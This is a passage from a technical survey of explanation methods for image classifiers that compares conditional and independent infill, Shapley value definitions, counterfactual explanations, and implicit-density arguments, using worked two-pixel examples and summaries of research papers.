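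## The view that infill puts the generative model into the explanation

Realistic infill makes composites look more like photographs, but it also makes a mask's score depend on what the infill model has learned. Suppose a classifier recognises robins only by the red breast, and a mask keeps only the bird's head. A good infill model has learned that such a head usually comes with a red breast, so it paints one. The classifier then gives the composite a high score, and the search returns the head as sufficient for "robin", although the classifier never used the head. Wäldchen and colleagues warned that infill can restore telltale detail in this way. The problem arises here because the infill model is good, since a model that had not learned what robins look like would not have painted the breast.

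### What the average over infills measures

Chang and colleagues want a mask's score to be the average of the classifier's predictions over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden region. To see what this average measures, write $q(c \mid x)$ for the classifier's probability and $p$ for the true probabilities in the data. Assume that the infill model is exact, so that it draws the hidden region $x_r$ from $p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})$. Assume also that the classifier matches the true class probabilities, so that $q = p$. Then

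$$\sum_{x_r} p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})\, q(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r) = \sum_{x_r} p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r) = \sum_{x_r} p(c, x_r \mid x_{\setminus r}) = p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}).$$

The resulting average is the probability, under the data distribution, of the class given the kept pixels, and the classifier no longer appears in it. A map made from such averages therefore describes the data. Any other classifier that matched the true probabilities would get the same map, however it worked inside.

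Real classifiers and infill models make errors. If $\hat p$ is the infill model's distribution, the average splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[q(c \mid x)] = p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) + \mathbb{E}_{p}[q(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x)] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[q(c \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[q(c \mid x)]\big).$$

The first part describes the data. The second is the classifier's average error on real pictures that share the kept pixels, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The third is the effect of the infill model's errors on the classifier's output. If the infill model is exact, the third part is zero, and the classifier affects the map only where its probabilities differ from the true ones.

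Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, derive the result for a perfect model and check it on survey data. They trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no facts about their use of other drugs. They measured each fact's importance by averaging the forest's output over realistic values for the facts left out. For comparison, they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of facts and measured how much each fact improved accuracy. The two sets of importance values agreed. The retrained forests show which facts are predictive in the data, so the explanation of the original forest seems to show much the same thing.

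### An example with two pixels

A two-pixel image illustrates the problem. Pixel $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ with probability 0.95. The classifier uses only $x_1$, giving the class a probability of 0.9 if $x_1$ is 1 and 0.1 if $x_1$ is 0. The table shows the scores for the image (1, 1). Conditional infill draws a missing pixel from its distribution given the kept pixel, while independent infill draws it without using the kept pixel.

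| Kept pixels | Conditional infill | Independent infill | Missing pixels set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The 0.86 is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1. If a preservation search accepts any mask that scores at least 0.85, it can report $x_2$, a pixel that the classifier never reads. In a deletion search, removing $x_1$ alone lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.86, so the one pixel that the classifier reads appears to hardly matter.

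A search for the best single pixel would still choose $x_1$ here, because 0.90 is higher than 0.86. But when a classifier combines several pixels, the search can choose one that the classifier doesn't read. Suppose the classifier reads three pixels, each of which independently agrees with an unread fourth pixel with probability 0.95. Its output is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of the three that are 1. If all four pixels in an image are 1, keeping the unread pixel scores 0.86, while keeping any one of the others scores about 0.85. The search then selects the unread pixel because it is the best predictor of the other three.

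Conditional infill can also make very different classifiers look alike. Suppose the two-pixel classifier is A, and classifier B reads only $x_2$, giving 0.86 if it is 1 and 0.14 if it is 0. Under conditional infill, $x_1$ alone scores 0.90 for A and 0.82 for B, and $x_2$ alone scores 0.86 for both. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that both classifiers use both pixels. Under independent infill, $x_1$ alone scores 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B, and $x_2$ alone scores 0.50 for A and 0.86 for B, which shows that each classifier reads a different pixel.

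Many infill models don't sample from a distribution. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that the GAN in FIDO always fills a given gap in the same way. In the two-pixel example, an infill model that always painted the most probable value would set $x_1$ to 1 whenever $x_2 = 1$. Keeping only $x_2$ would then score 0.90, and removing $x_1$ would have no effect. Drawing several samples would reduce this exaggeration but not the difference between 0.86 and 0.50.

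A supporter of conditional infill can reply that 0.86 is correct because it is the classifier's average output on real images in which $x_2$ is 1. That average is useful if the classifier will be used under the same conditions in which the data were collected. But people often use masks to look for shortcuts, which are dangerous because those conditions can change. If $x_2$ came to agree with $x_1$ only half the time, the average would fall to 0.50 without any change in the classifier. A mask that highlighted $x_2$ would then be a poor guide to what the classifier depends on.

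### Relevant and unpredictable pixels

In the two-pixel example, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by $0.8(1-r)$ if the infill uses the correct value of $r$, the probability that $x_2$ agrees with $x_1$. The drop is 0.40 when $x_2$ gives no information about $x_1$, 0.04 when $r$ is 0.95, and zero when the pixels always agree. The classifier depends equally on $x_1$ in all three cases.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) noticed this effect in attribution maps in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. Their method slides a 10-by-10-pixel patch across the picture, replaces its content with ten random samples, and measures how far the log-odds fall. They compared samples taken from the same place in other photographs with samples from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels. With the Gaussian, a pixel appears important only if it is both relevant to the class and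 hard to predict from its neighbours.

They consider this an improvement, because predictable pixels are redundant and the maps concentrate more on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, for example, the map made with samples from other photographs had marked pixels that were very easy to predict. But a classifier may well use redundant pixels, in which case the map has the false negatives that Popescu and colleagues warned about. The comparison also relied on looking at maps of selected photographs, so it is better evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful.

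Yi and colleagues restate the two conditions and replace the Gaussian with a neural network that predicts a patch from its surroundings. They show why a crude conditional model isn't enough. For a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, a classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.44. Gaussian samples in the background lowered this to 0.16, and Gaussian samples in the bird to 0.19. The background therefore seemed more important than the bird, apparently because the samples looked unnatural. Replacing the background with patches from the neural network hardly changed the output.

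Patch size also matters, because a single pixel is much easier to predict than a whole patch. Yi and colleagues use patches of 8 by 8 pixels because these give maps that people can easily understand, and they note that the best size differs between pictures. Changing the patch size therefore changes how much the infill model can reconstruct, which changes the map even though the classifier stays the same.

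The same preference should affect mask searches. The preservation objective gives no reason to keep anything that the infill model can reconstruct from the rest. The mask is then partly a short description from which that infill model can rebuild the evidence, and a better infill model would need a shorter description.

### The dispute over Shapley values

The choice between conditional and independent infill also divides researchers who work on Shapley values. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the inputs could become known:

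$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $R$ is one of the possible orders, $S_R$ contains the inputs known before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. A Shapley value credits each input separately, while a mask reports one region.

In the two-pixel example with conditional infill, learning $x_1$ first raises the score by 0.40, and learning it after $x_2$ raises the score by 0.04, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.22. Pixel $x_2$, which the classifier does not use, gets 0.18. With independent infill, $x_1$ gets 0.40 and $x_2$ gets 0.

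Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example in which the two inputs always agree, and conclude on causal grounds that conditional infill is wrong for explaining an algorithm. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 is evidence that $x_1$ is also 1, but setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$. They distinguish an object's properties from the numbers fed into a program. Only those numbers cause the output, and changing some of them leaves the others with their usual distribution. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, used independent infill as an approximation because conditional infill was hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was already the right quantity, and they warn against attempts to "improve" it.

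Their argument doesn't directly support grey patches or blur. Their rule preserves the dependences among the missing inputs, so it would fill the hidden region of a photograph with the same region of another photograph chosen at random. These heuristic infills still share the rule's main advantage, which is that keeping or removing a pixel the classifier ignores never changes the score, provided the infill doesn't depend on which pixels the mask keeps.

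Frye and colleagues reply that a model's formula is a poor guide to what the model depends on. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, replacing $x_1$ with $x_2$ in the formula changes no output on real data. Independent infill would then move all of $x_1$'s credit to $x_2$. Conditional infill would give both versions the same explanation, which Frye and colleagues consider correct because nobody could tell the versions apart in use.

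They also share Chang and colleagues' concern about inputs unlike the training data. In the two-pixel example, the pixels disagree in 5% of real images, but they disagree in half of the composites when the search keeps $x_2$ and fills in $x_1$ independently. If the classifier had learned to respond oddly when the pixels disagree, this would strongly affect the explanation but hardly affect the classifier's accuracy.

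Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified all these outliers, so a correct explanation should give the most credit to those five features. With independent infill, the explanation got this wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional infill made far fewer mistakes. Independent infill makes these mistakes because combining two ordinary points can produce a new outlier. This is strong evidence against using independent infill to explain a detector of broken correlations. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distribution, which nobody knows for photographs.

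Chen and colleagues argue that whether an explanation should be "true to the model or true to the data" depends on its purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained why a model predicted that loan applicants would default. They replaced up to ten of the most important features with their average values, and the predicted risk fell much further when they had ranked the features using independent infill. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model such as theirs, the Shapley value with independent infill is exactly the change that results from setting a feature to its average.

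The second experiment used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional infill identified more of the 40 than independent infill did when the model being explained used only a few of many correlated genes. But independent infill worked about as well with a different model that spread its weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore train a model for that purpose and doesn't need to build the data into the explanation of another model.

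*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the disagreement more precise by defining three kinds of irrelevant input. An input is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, whatever the other inputs are. It is marginally irrelevant if knowing it alone gives no information about the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information once the other inputs are known. If the class depends only on $x_1$, then $x_2$ is functionally and conditionally irrelevant but can still be marginally relevant. The score of 0.86 for keeping $x_2$ alone reflects this marginal relevance.

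Raskutti and colleagues don't consider any of these definitions universally correct, and they advise benchmarking methods against each other only when they target the same definition. That seems right, but the choice of definition isn't arbitrary once someone has stated a question. "Which pixels does this classifier use?" is a question about the function, and conditional infill alone can't answer it.

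### Models that behave differently on altered inputs

Independent infill has a weakness that a dishonest developer could exploit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a 2020 demonstration in which Slack and colleagues built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, when they received real data. The models behaved differently on the inputs that the explanation method creates, which are unlike the real data. The resulting Shapley values assigned no credit to the sensitive feature.

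An image classifier could do the same. It might label real photographs by a watermark in the corner but use the object whenever the image contained a grey patch. A mask search with grey infill would then outline the object, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs would look normal.

Frye and colleagues showed a milder form of the problem using US census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network's predictions matched the old one's for 98.5% of the people. The importance of sex fell to zero with independent infill, but the explanation stayed similar with conditional infill.

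Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure to detect bias. But it may be correct about the function, since the new network had learned to ignore that entry. The zero doesn't show whether the network uses other entries that reveal a person's sex. Conditional infill indicates that it may, but doesn't establish it, because an entry can also get credit merely by being correlated with legitimate ones. An auditor would need both results and some knowledge of which entries are related to sex.

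Explanations that use realistic infill can still be manipulated. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that changes to a model in regions with little data can also distort explanations based on conditional averages. If a conditional method uses a second trained model, a manipulator can target that model too. In a mask search, someone could alter the infill model and leave the classifier unchanged.

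### Attempts at a compromise

Yeh and colleagues try to satisfy both sides by multiplying the model's output for a composite by the composite's density in the data, so that unrealistic composites count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the result explains this product rather than the model. In their example, two inputs follow independent standard normal distributions and the model's output is $\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone. In the version that averages over many infills, the explanation therefore assigns no importance to $x_1$, the only input the model uses.

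Taufiq and colleagues' own method draws infill independently but uses only the composites that fall inside a chosen region, such as the part of input space that contains the data. In practice, another trained model can be used to filter out composites that aren't realistic enough. *cc-Shapley* (2026) instead intervenes on the features that form the context for the feature under study.

Applying these rules to the two-pixel example shows how hard the problem is to avoid. The table assumes that Yeh and colleagues' method sets missing pixels to 0 and that Taufiq and colleagues' method discards composites in which the pixels disagree. Values in different rows aren't on the same scale.

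| Treatment of missing pixels | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional infill | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Independent infill | 0.40 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Yeh and colleagues: set to 0, output multiplied by density | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Taufiq and colleagues: independent infill, unrealistic composites discarded | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both compromises give the unread pixel about half the credit. In Taufiq and colleagues' method, this depends on which images count as realistic. Images with disagreeing pixels make up 5% of the data, and if that is enough for them to count, the result is the same as for independent infill. A compromise may still work better when inputs depend less on each other. But nearby pixels in photographs are strongly dependent, and any rule that rejects unusual combinations lets one pixel stand in for another.

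### Faithful and plausible counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations raise the same issue. They change a picture until the classifier assigns it to another class, to show which changes were enough. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. One result looked almost identical to the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked like a real 7. The classifier gave all three a high probability of being a 7.

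The convincing 7 came from a method that uses a VAE to keep its results realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the VAE supplied the information about what a 7 looks like, so the picture did not show whether the classifier had learned this too. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, $p(x \mid c)$, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. A faithful counterfactual should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what realistic examples look like.

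Their method therefore uses no separate generative model. It searches for a picture that the classifier assigns to the target class, and penalises distance from the original and high energy (the negative logit of the target class). It also penalises pictures about which the classifier is uncertain, meaning those with many labels that the classifier can't reasonably rule out. The method uses held-out examples to determine which labels these are.

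Altmeyer and colleagues measure faithfulness as the average distance between the counterfactual and samples generated from the classifier. They generate these samples by starting with random pictures and repeatedly lowering the energy while adding a little noise. They measure plausibility the same way, but with real pictures of the target class instead of generated samples. They report that their method is competitive with the best existing ones, but the faithfulness test favours it by design, because the method's search lowers the same energy that defines the samples.

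The energy comes from a logit, so $p_\theta$ is the implicit density model, and Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit-based masks applies here too. Altmeyer and colleagues thus replace the external generative model with the implicit one. This is an improvement for finding out what the classifier's weights contain, but not necessarily for finding out how it classifies images.

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) works more directly with the classifier's decision. Part of its method depends only on the classifier. This part takes the features from which the classifier's last layer computes its logits, and treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror. Moving a picture's features straight to the boundary makes the two classes equally probable, and moving them the same distance beyond it swaps their probabilities.

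However, the method uses a trained network to convert features back into pixels so that the result can be shown as a picture. Part of that training rewards the network for producing pictures that a second network classifies as real. When the network was simply rewarded for staying close to the original, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer. A rule that ties distances between pictures to distances between features prevented this. The classifier determines the target features, but the trained network still influences what the viewer sees.

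### Removing pixels without an infill model

A second network can predict the classifier's output directly from the kept inputs, without generating images. Frye and colleagues trained such a network, and on handwritten digits its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.0121, compared with 0.0257 for their generative model and 0.0448 for independent infill. This approach avoids artificial composites, but its target is still the conditional average, so it would give $x_2$ the same score of 0.86.

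Yeh and colleagues add that such a network can overfit its training data. If a set of kept pixels occurs in only one training picture, the prediction that best fits the training data is the classifier's output for that picture. A sufficiently flexible network could then produce the same output whichever pixels remained, so no pixel would appear more important than the others.

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) avoids both infill and additional training by removing pixels inside the classifier. The current version of the method works for convolutional networks, in which each value in a layer depends on a small window of the layer before. The network receives the complete photograph and a mask. After a convolution, the algorithm sets a value to zero if the share of its window that the mask keeps is no higher than a threshold. It then passes an updated mask to the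 next layer and repeats the process. If the mask removes nothing, the network gives exactly its original output.

Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to zero in their experiments, so a value is removed only if its window is completely hidden. If a window of nine pixels contains one kept pixel and eight hidden ones, the value remains and can still carry information about the hidden pixels, which they call leakage. Raising the threshold reduces leakage but also removes values that depend on kept pixels near the edge of the mask.

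The method was tested on three classifiers, using 150 photographs from each of three datasets. For each photograph, a small set of pixels that was enough to keep the classification was found and pasted onto 100 single-colour backgrounds. On average, the classification survived on 30 to 40% more backgrounds than with sets found using fixed replacement colours. The method's sets also transferred better to other classifiers. These results suggest that searching with a fixed colour often finds pixels that work only with that colour. No single colour was best for every classifier and dataset.

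The evidence is weaker for more demanding backgrounds. When Chanchal and colleagues took pixels that were required to preserve 90% of the original confidence and pasted them onto photographs of other classes, the classifier kept its original classification only about 20% of the time. They point out that the pasted pixels then have to override the background's own class.

Activation-Deactivation also selects very different regions from methods that fill masked pixels with a fixed colour. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the pixel sets for different fixed colours overlapped by 0.56 to 0.78. Their highest overlap with the Activation-Deactivation sets was between 0.20 and 0.47, depending on the classifier and dataset. For a photograph of an ibex, only the Activation-Deactivation set included any part of the animal, which makes that set a more plausible explanation but not necessarily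 one more faithful to the classifier.

In the two-pixel example, this way of removing pixels would give $x_2$ no credit, because no infill model reconstructs $x_1$ from it. Chanchal and colleagues also say their method keeps the input within the data distribution. That is true of the photograph that enters the network, but later layers receive blocks of zeros that ordinary photographs may never produce. A zero is still a replacement value, so Chang and colleagues' objection to blur applies to those layers too.

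## Whether perturbed images move towards high-density regions

According to Srinivas and Fleuret, the search for extremal perturbations produces composites with a high implicit density. The search would move a picture towards real photographs only if the implicit density resembled the data distribution. Generative infill adds a third distribution, that of the infill model, which can differ from the other two.

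### What raising a logit does to the implicit density

A preservation search on the logit favours composites with a high implicit density for the class, while a deletion search favours composites with a low one. But a deletion search can still raise the image's implicit density over all classes. Suppose a photograph has logits of 6 for "robin" and 1 for "sparrow", and a deletion search changes them to 2 and 7. The density for "robin" falls to about 2% of its original value, but the sum of the exponentials rises from about 406 to 1,104, so the density over all classes is 2.7 times its original value. A search that scores probabilities or log-odds can move either density up or down, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the score.

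Ordinary training does not fit the implicit density to the data, so only an experiment can show whether a high implicit density goes with realism. Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. One version was ordinary. They trained another with score-matching, a method for fitting a density model without computing its total $Z$. The "score" is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels, and the ideal objective would make the model's score equal that of the data:

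$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Nobody knows the score of the data, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that needs only example pictures:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\rVert^2\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

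The trace adds up the curvature of the log-density over all pixels and is negative at a peak. Minimising the objective therefore puts real pictures near peaks, where the slope is small and the density falls off in every direction. For example, if there is only one pixel, the data have mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the bracket averages $-1/s^2 + 2/s^4$. This is 1 when $s^2 = 1$ and about −0.05 when $s^2 = 16$. Its minimum is −0.125, at the correct variance of $s^2 = 4$.

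For a classifier, the log-density for a class is the logit plus a constant. Computing the trace exactly would be very slow, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimate it from how much the logit changes when they add faint random noise $v$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i(x)\big) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[f_i(x+v) - f_i(x)\big].$$

Score-matching thus trains the network to lower its logit when a picture becomes noisy. Without a further penalty, the trace fell towards minus infinity because the density developed a spike at every training picture. For the third network, Srinivas and Fleuret used what they call anti-score-matching, which rewards a high trace up to a limit. For the fourth, they only penalised large logit gradients and did not try to fit a density.

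They then generated pictures from each network by starting with random inputs and changing the pixels to raise one class's logit. They scored these pictures with the GAN-test, which measures how often a separately trained classifier assigns a generated picture to the intended class.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
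| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a penalty on the gradient | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The most important result for masks comes from a simpler test, in which Srinivas and Fleuret added noise of different strengths to pictures from the dataset and computed the ratio of each noisy picture's implicit density to the original's. On average, the ordinary network gave the noisy pictures a higher density than the originals. With anti-score-matching, the density rose even more steeply, while score-matching and the gradient penalty both reduced this effect. Raising a logit of an ordinary network can therefore move a picture further from real data.

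The average density ratio may overstate how often density increases. Each ratio is the exponential of the change in a logit, so a few pictures can dominate the average. If nine logits out of ten fall by 1 and the tenth rises by 3, the average ratio is about 2.3, although density has fallen for most of the pictures. Even so, an implicit density that fitted the data well should not increase greatly for any noisy picture.

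The generated pictures support the same conclusion. None looked realistic, although the separate classifier recognised more than half of those from the ordinary network. Evidently, a picture can contain enough of a class's features for a classifier to recognise it without looking like a photograph.

The comparison between the four networks is less reliable than the table suggests. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret report GAN-test scores for 20 combinations of score-matching settings, ranging from 0.97% to 85.64%. Seven of the 20 scored below the ordinary network. Even with the smallest weight on score-matching, the scores ranged from 65.52% to 82.81%. A difference of 13 percentage points between two networks could therefore be largely due to the settings or chance, though the very low score for anti-score-matching is harder to explain that way.

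Srinivas and Fleuret also compared the networks' gradient maps. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked least relevant with the picture's average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The ordinary network classified the altered pictures more accurately when the maps came from the score-matched network or the one with the gradient penalty than when they were its own. Srinivas and Fleuret take this as support for their view that gradients look orderly when the implicit density fits the data. But a map from another network can't reflect quirks that only the ordinary network has, so the result may also mean that the other networks' maps were simply better at finding the object.

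All these experiments concern gradients, noise and generated pictures, not optimised masks. A mask search can't change pixels freely, and blurring part of a picture is very different from adding noise to all of it. The experiments refute the general assumption that a higher logit means a more realistic image, but they don't measure how realistic the composites from a mask search are.

### Changes that leave the surface of real images

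Most possible arrays of pixels look like static, and researchers often picture the real photographs as lying on a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrays. A small change to a photograph then has one part that runs along the surface, such as a slight turn of the bird's head, and another that leads away from it, such as faint static. Srinivas and colleagues measured which part affects a classifier more. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if the following ratio is small:

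$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2},$$

where $u$ is random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of it that leads away from the surface. They prove that for very faint noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the surface. For example, if a gradient has length 1 along the surface and length 3 away from it, the ratio is 9/10. A search that takes a step along this gradient moves the picture three times as far off the surface as along it.

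Srinivas and colleagues tested ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a simpler relative of the VAE, and split random noise into a part along the surface and a part leading off it. The outputs of ordinary classifiers changed more in response to the part leading off the surface. These outputs were class probabilities, so the result is relevant to Fong and Vedaldi's masks as well as to logit-based ones.

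As training put more emphasis on resisting small disturbances, the classifiers first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. With still more emphasis, they also stopped responding to changes along the surface, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Their gradients most resembled a diffusion model's when the emphasis was intermediate. The pattern was similar across several training methods and ten random starting points, but it still depends on the autoencoder, which only approximates the surface.

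A gradient-based mask search on an ordinary classifier therefore starts with a tendency to leave the data, but the mask limits how far it can follow that tendency. If $b$ is a fixed blurred copy of the photograph, and one mask value $m_k$ controls a block of pixels, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_k} = \sum_{u \in \text{block } k} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'_u}\,(x_u - b_u),$$

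where $x'$ is the composite. In Fong and Vedaldi's masks, each value controls about 64 pixels. The search can only restore or remove the detail in the whole block, and pixel gradients that have no systematic relation to that detail tend to cancel in the sum. The restriction to coarse masks that keeps out adversarial patterns thus also keeps the search from following most of the gradient off the surface. But the blur itself can take the picture off the surface, and no mask value between 0 and 1 can prevent that if the class score favours a partly blurred picture. Srinivas and colleagues' theorem also covers only very small changes, whereas a mask may blur most of a photograph.

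### Why heuristic infill has no pull towards realism

Fong and Vedaldi's objective doesn't reward realism, because its penalties apply to the mask rather than the resulting image. Two masks that have the same size and roughness and give the same class probability score the same, even if one image could pass for a photograph with a shallow depth of field and the other looks like a collage. The objectives for extremal perturbations and MP2 don't reward realism either.

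The search could still move towards more realistic images if the classifier reliably gave them higher scores. The noise experiment shows that we can't safely assume this of logits. The infill also affects realism, but the researcher chooses it before the search begins.

Computing the density of the composites under a good generative model of photographs may not settle the matter, because blurring a picture or inserting a grey patch can raise its density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, blurred 192 photographs of faces to six different degrees and estimated the density of each version under a diffusion model. Blur always raised the density, and stronger blur raised it more. They also cite a 2024 study by Ben-Hamu and colleagues in which inserting a grey patch into a picture raised its density under a flow model, another kind of generative model.

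An image can have high density without being realistic, because a distribution over many variables puts almost none of its probability on its most probable points. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is more than 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails, but it will almost certainly never occur, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads. Statisticians call those sequences typical. A heavily blurred picture is somewhat like the all-heads sequence, since every pixel is close to the value predicted from its neighbours. It can have a very high density and still lie in a part of image space that contains almost no photographs.

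Karczewski and colleagues found direct evidence of such images. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture by moving in steps towards higher density, and it normally adds a little fresh noise at each step. They ran this process normally up to a chosen point and then left out the fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, the resulting pictures had higher density than all 512 normally generated ones at every noise level they tried. Models of larger pictures produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings (although the training data contained no cartoons) or blurry photographs, depending on when they stopped adding noise.

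They also report a 97% correlation between a picture's estimated density and how little information it contains, measured by the size of its compressed file. Their 1,344 pictures were the same kind of face photographs at seven levels of blur, including no blur, so the blur probably produced much of this correlation. It is therefore weaker evidence of how density varies among unaltered photographs.

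Grey and blurred composites may thus have a higher density than the original photographs under some generative models, but this would not mean that the search had made them more realistic. Blur would probably raise the density whichever region the mask selected and however the classifier responded. However, Karczewski and colleagues blurred whole pictures and did not examine how density is affected by the boundary that a mask creates between sharp and blurred areas.

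### What generative infill guarantees

An infill model that samples from a distribution usually fills the gap with content typical of that distribution, given the pixels the mask keeps. This keeps the composite close to the data only if the distribution is accurate for that gap. The Gaussian infill that Yi and colleagues criticised used an inaccurate distribution. The GAN in FIDO doesn't provide a density, so one can't check how probable its output is under its own distribution.

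Accurate infill is especially difficult under the preservation objective. Agarwal and Nguyen examined this with 50 photographs from ImageNet's bird classes, using a segmentation model to outline each bird and DeepFill-v1 to fill in either the bird or everything else. The results looked realistic when DeepFill-v1 replaced the bird, but when it replaced the background, it pasted parts of the bird, including feathers and beaks, into the scenery.

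These composites had moved away from the data in a way that would probably raise the class score. A background with extra beaks looks less like a photograph but contains more evidence for "bird". A preservation search adjusts the mask to raise the score, so it would not avoid such composites and could even favour kept pixels from which the infill model generates misplaced feathers and beaks. The region FIDO identifies as sufficient would then be sufficient partly because of an error in the infill.

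This evidence is only suggestive, because Agarwal and Nguyen judged the images by eye and took their masks from the segmentation model rather than from a search. A mask that FIDO finds may keep scattered parts of both the bird and the background, which would give DeepFill-v1 more context for filling in the rest. Newer infill models would also make fewer mistakes of this kind, since Lindl and colleagues measured LaMa's composites as much closer to real photographs than DeepFill-v1's.

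Agarwal and Nguyen suggest in *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models* that infill models which also receive a class label could improve the maps further. Such models would probably generate better birds and backgrounds. But if the label were the class under study, it would bias the infill directly towards that class before the search began. The composites could become more realistic, and the classifier's high score for them would be weaker evidence about the pixels that the mask kept.

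### Diffusion with a built-in pull

Some methods do pull images towards a density model at every step. They use a classifier to guide a diffusion model and produce counterfactual explanations. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, describe a recent example that can add a smile to a face or turn a brown horse into a zebra. It begins by adding noise to the photograph, then removes the noise in steps. If $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, the basic guided step is

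$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_t) - \Sigma_\theta(z_t)\,\nabla L(z_t),\; \Sigma_\theta(z_t)\big).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of a slightly less noisy picture, $\Sigma_\theta$ is the variance of the step, and $L$ is a loss that is low when the classifier assigns the picture to the new class. In a standard diffusion model, $\mu_\theta$ already contains a step up the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures. For a small step with variance $\beta_t$, the update moves the picture roughly in the direction

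$$\beta_t\big[\nabla \log p_t(z_t) - \nabla L(z_t)\big],$$

apart from a rescaling of the whole picture. The first term comes from the diffusion model and the second from the classifier. If the loss were simply the negative logarithm of the class probability, Bayes' rule would make the bracket equal to $\nabla \log p_t(z_t \mid c)$, the gradient of the log-density for the new class $c$. The update would then move the picture towards images that are probable for that class. A mask search with blur has no counterpart to the first term.

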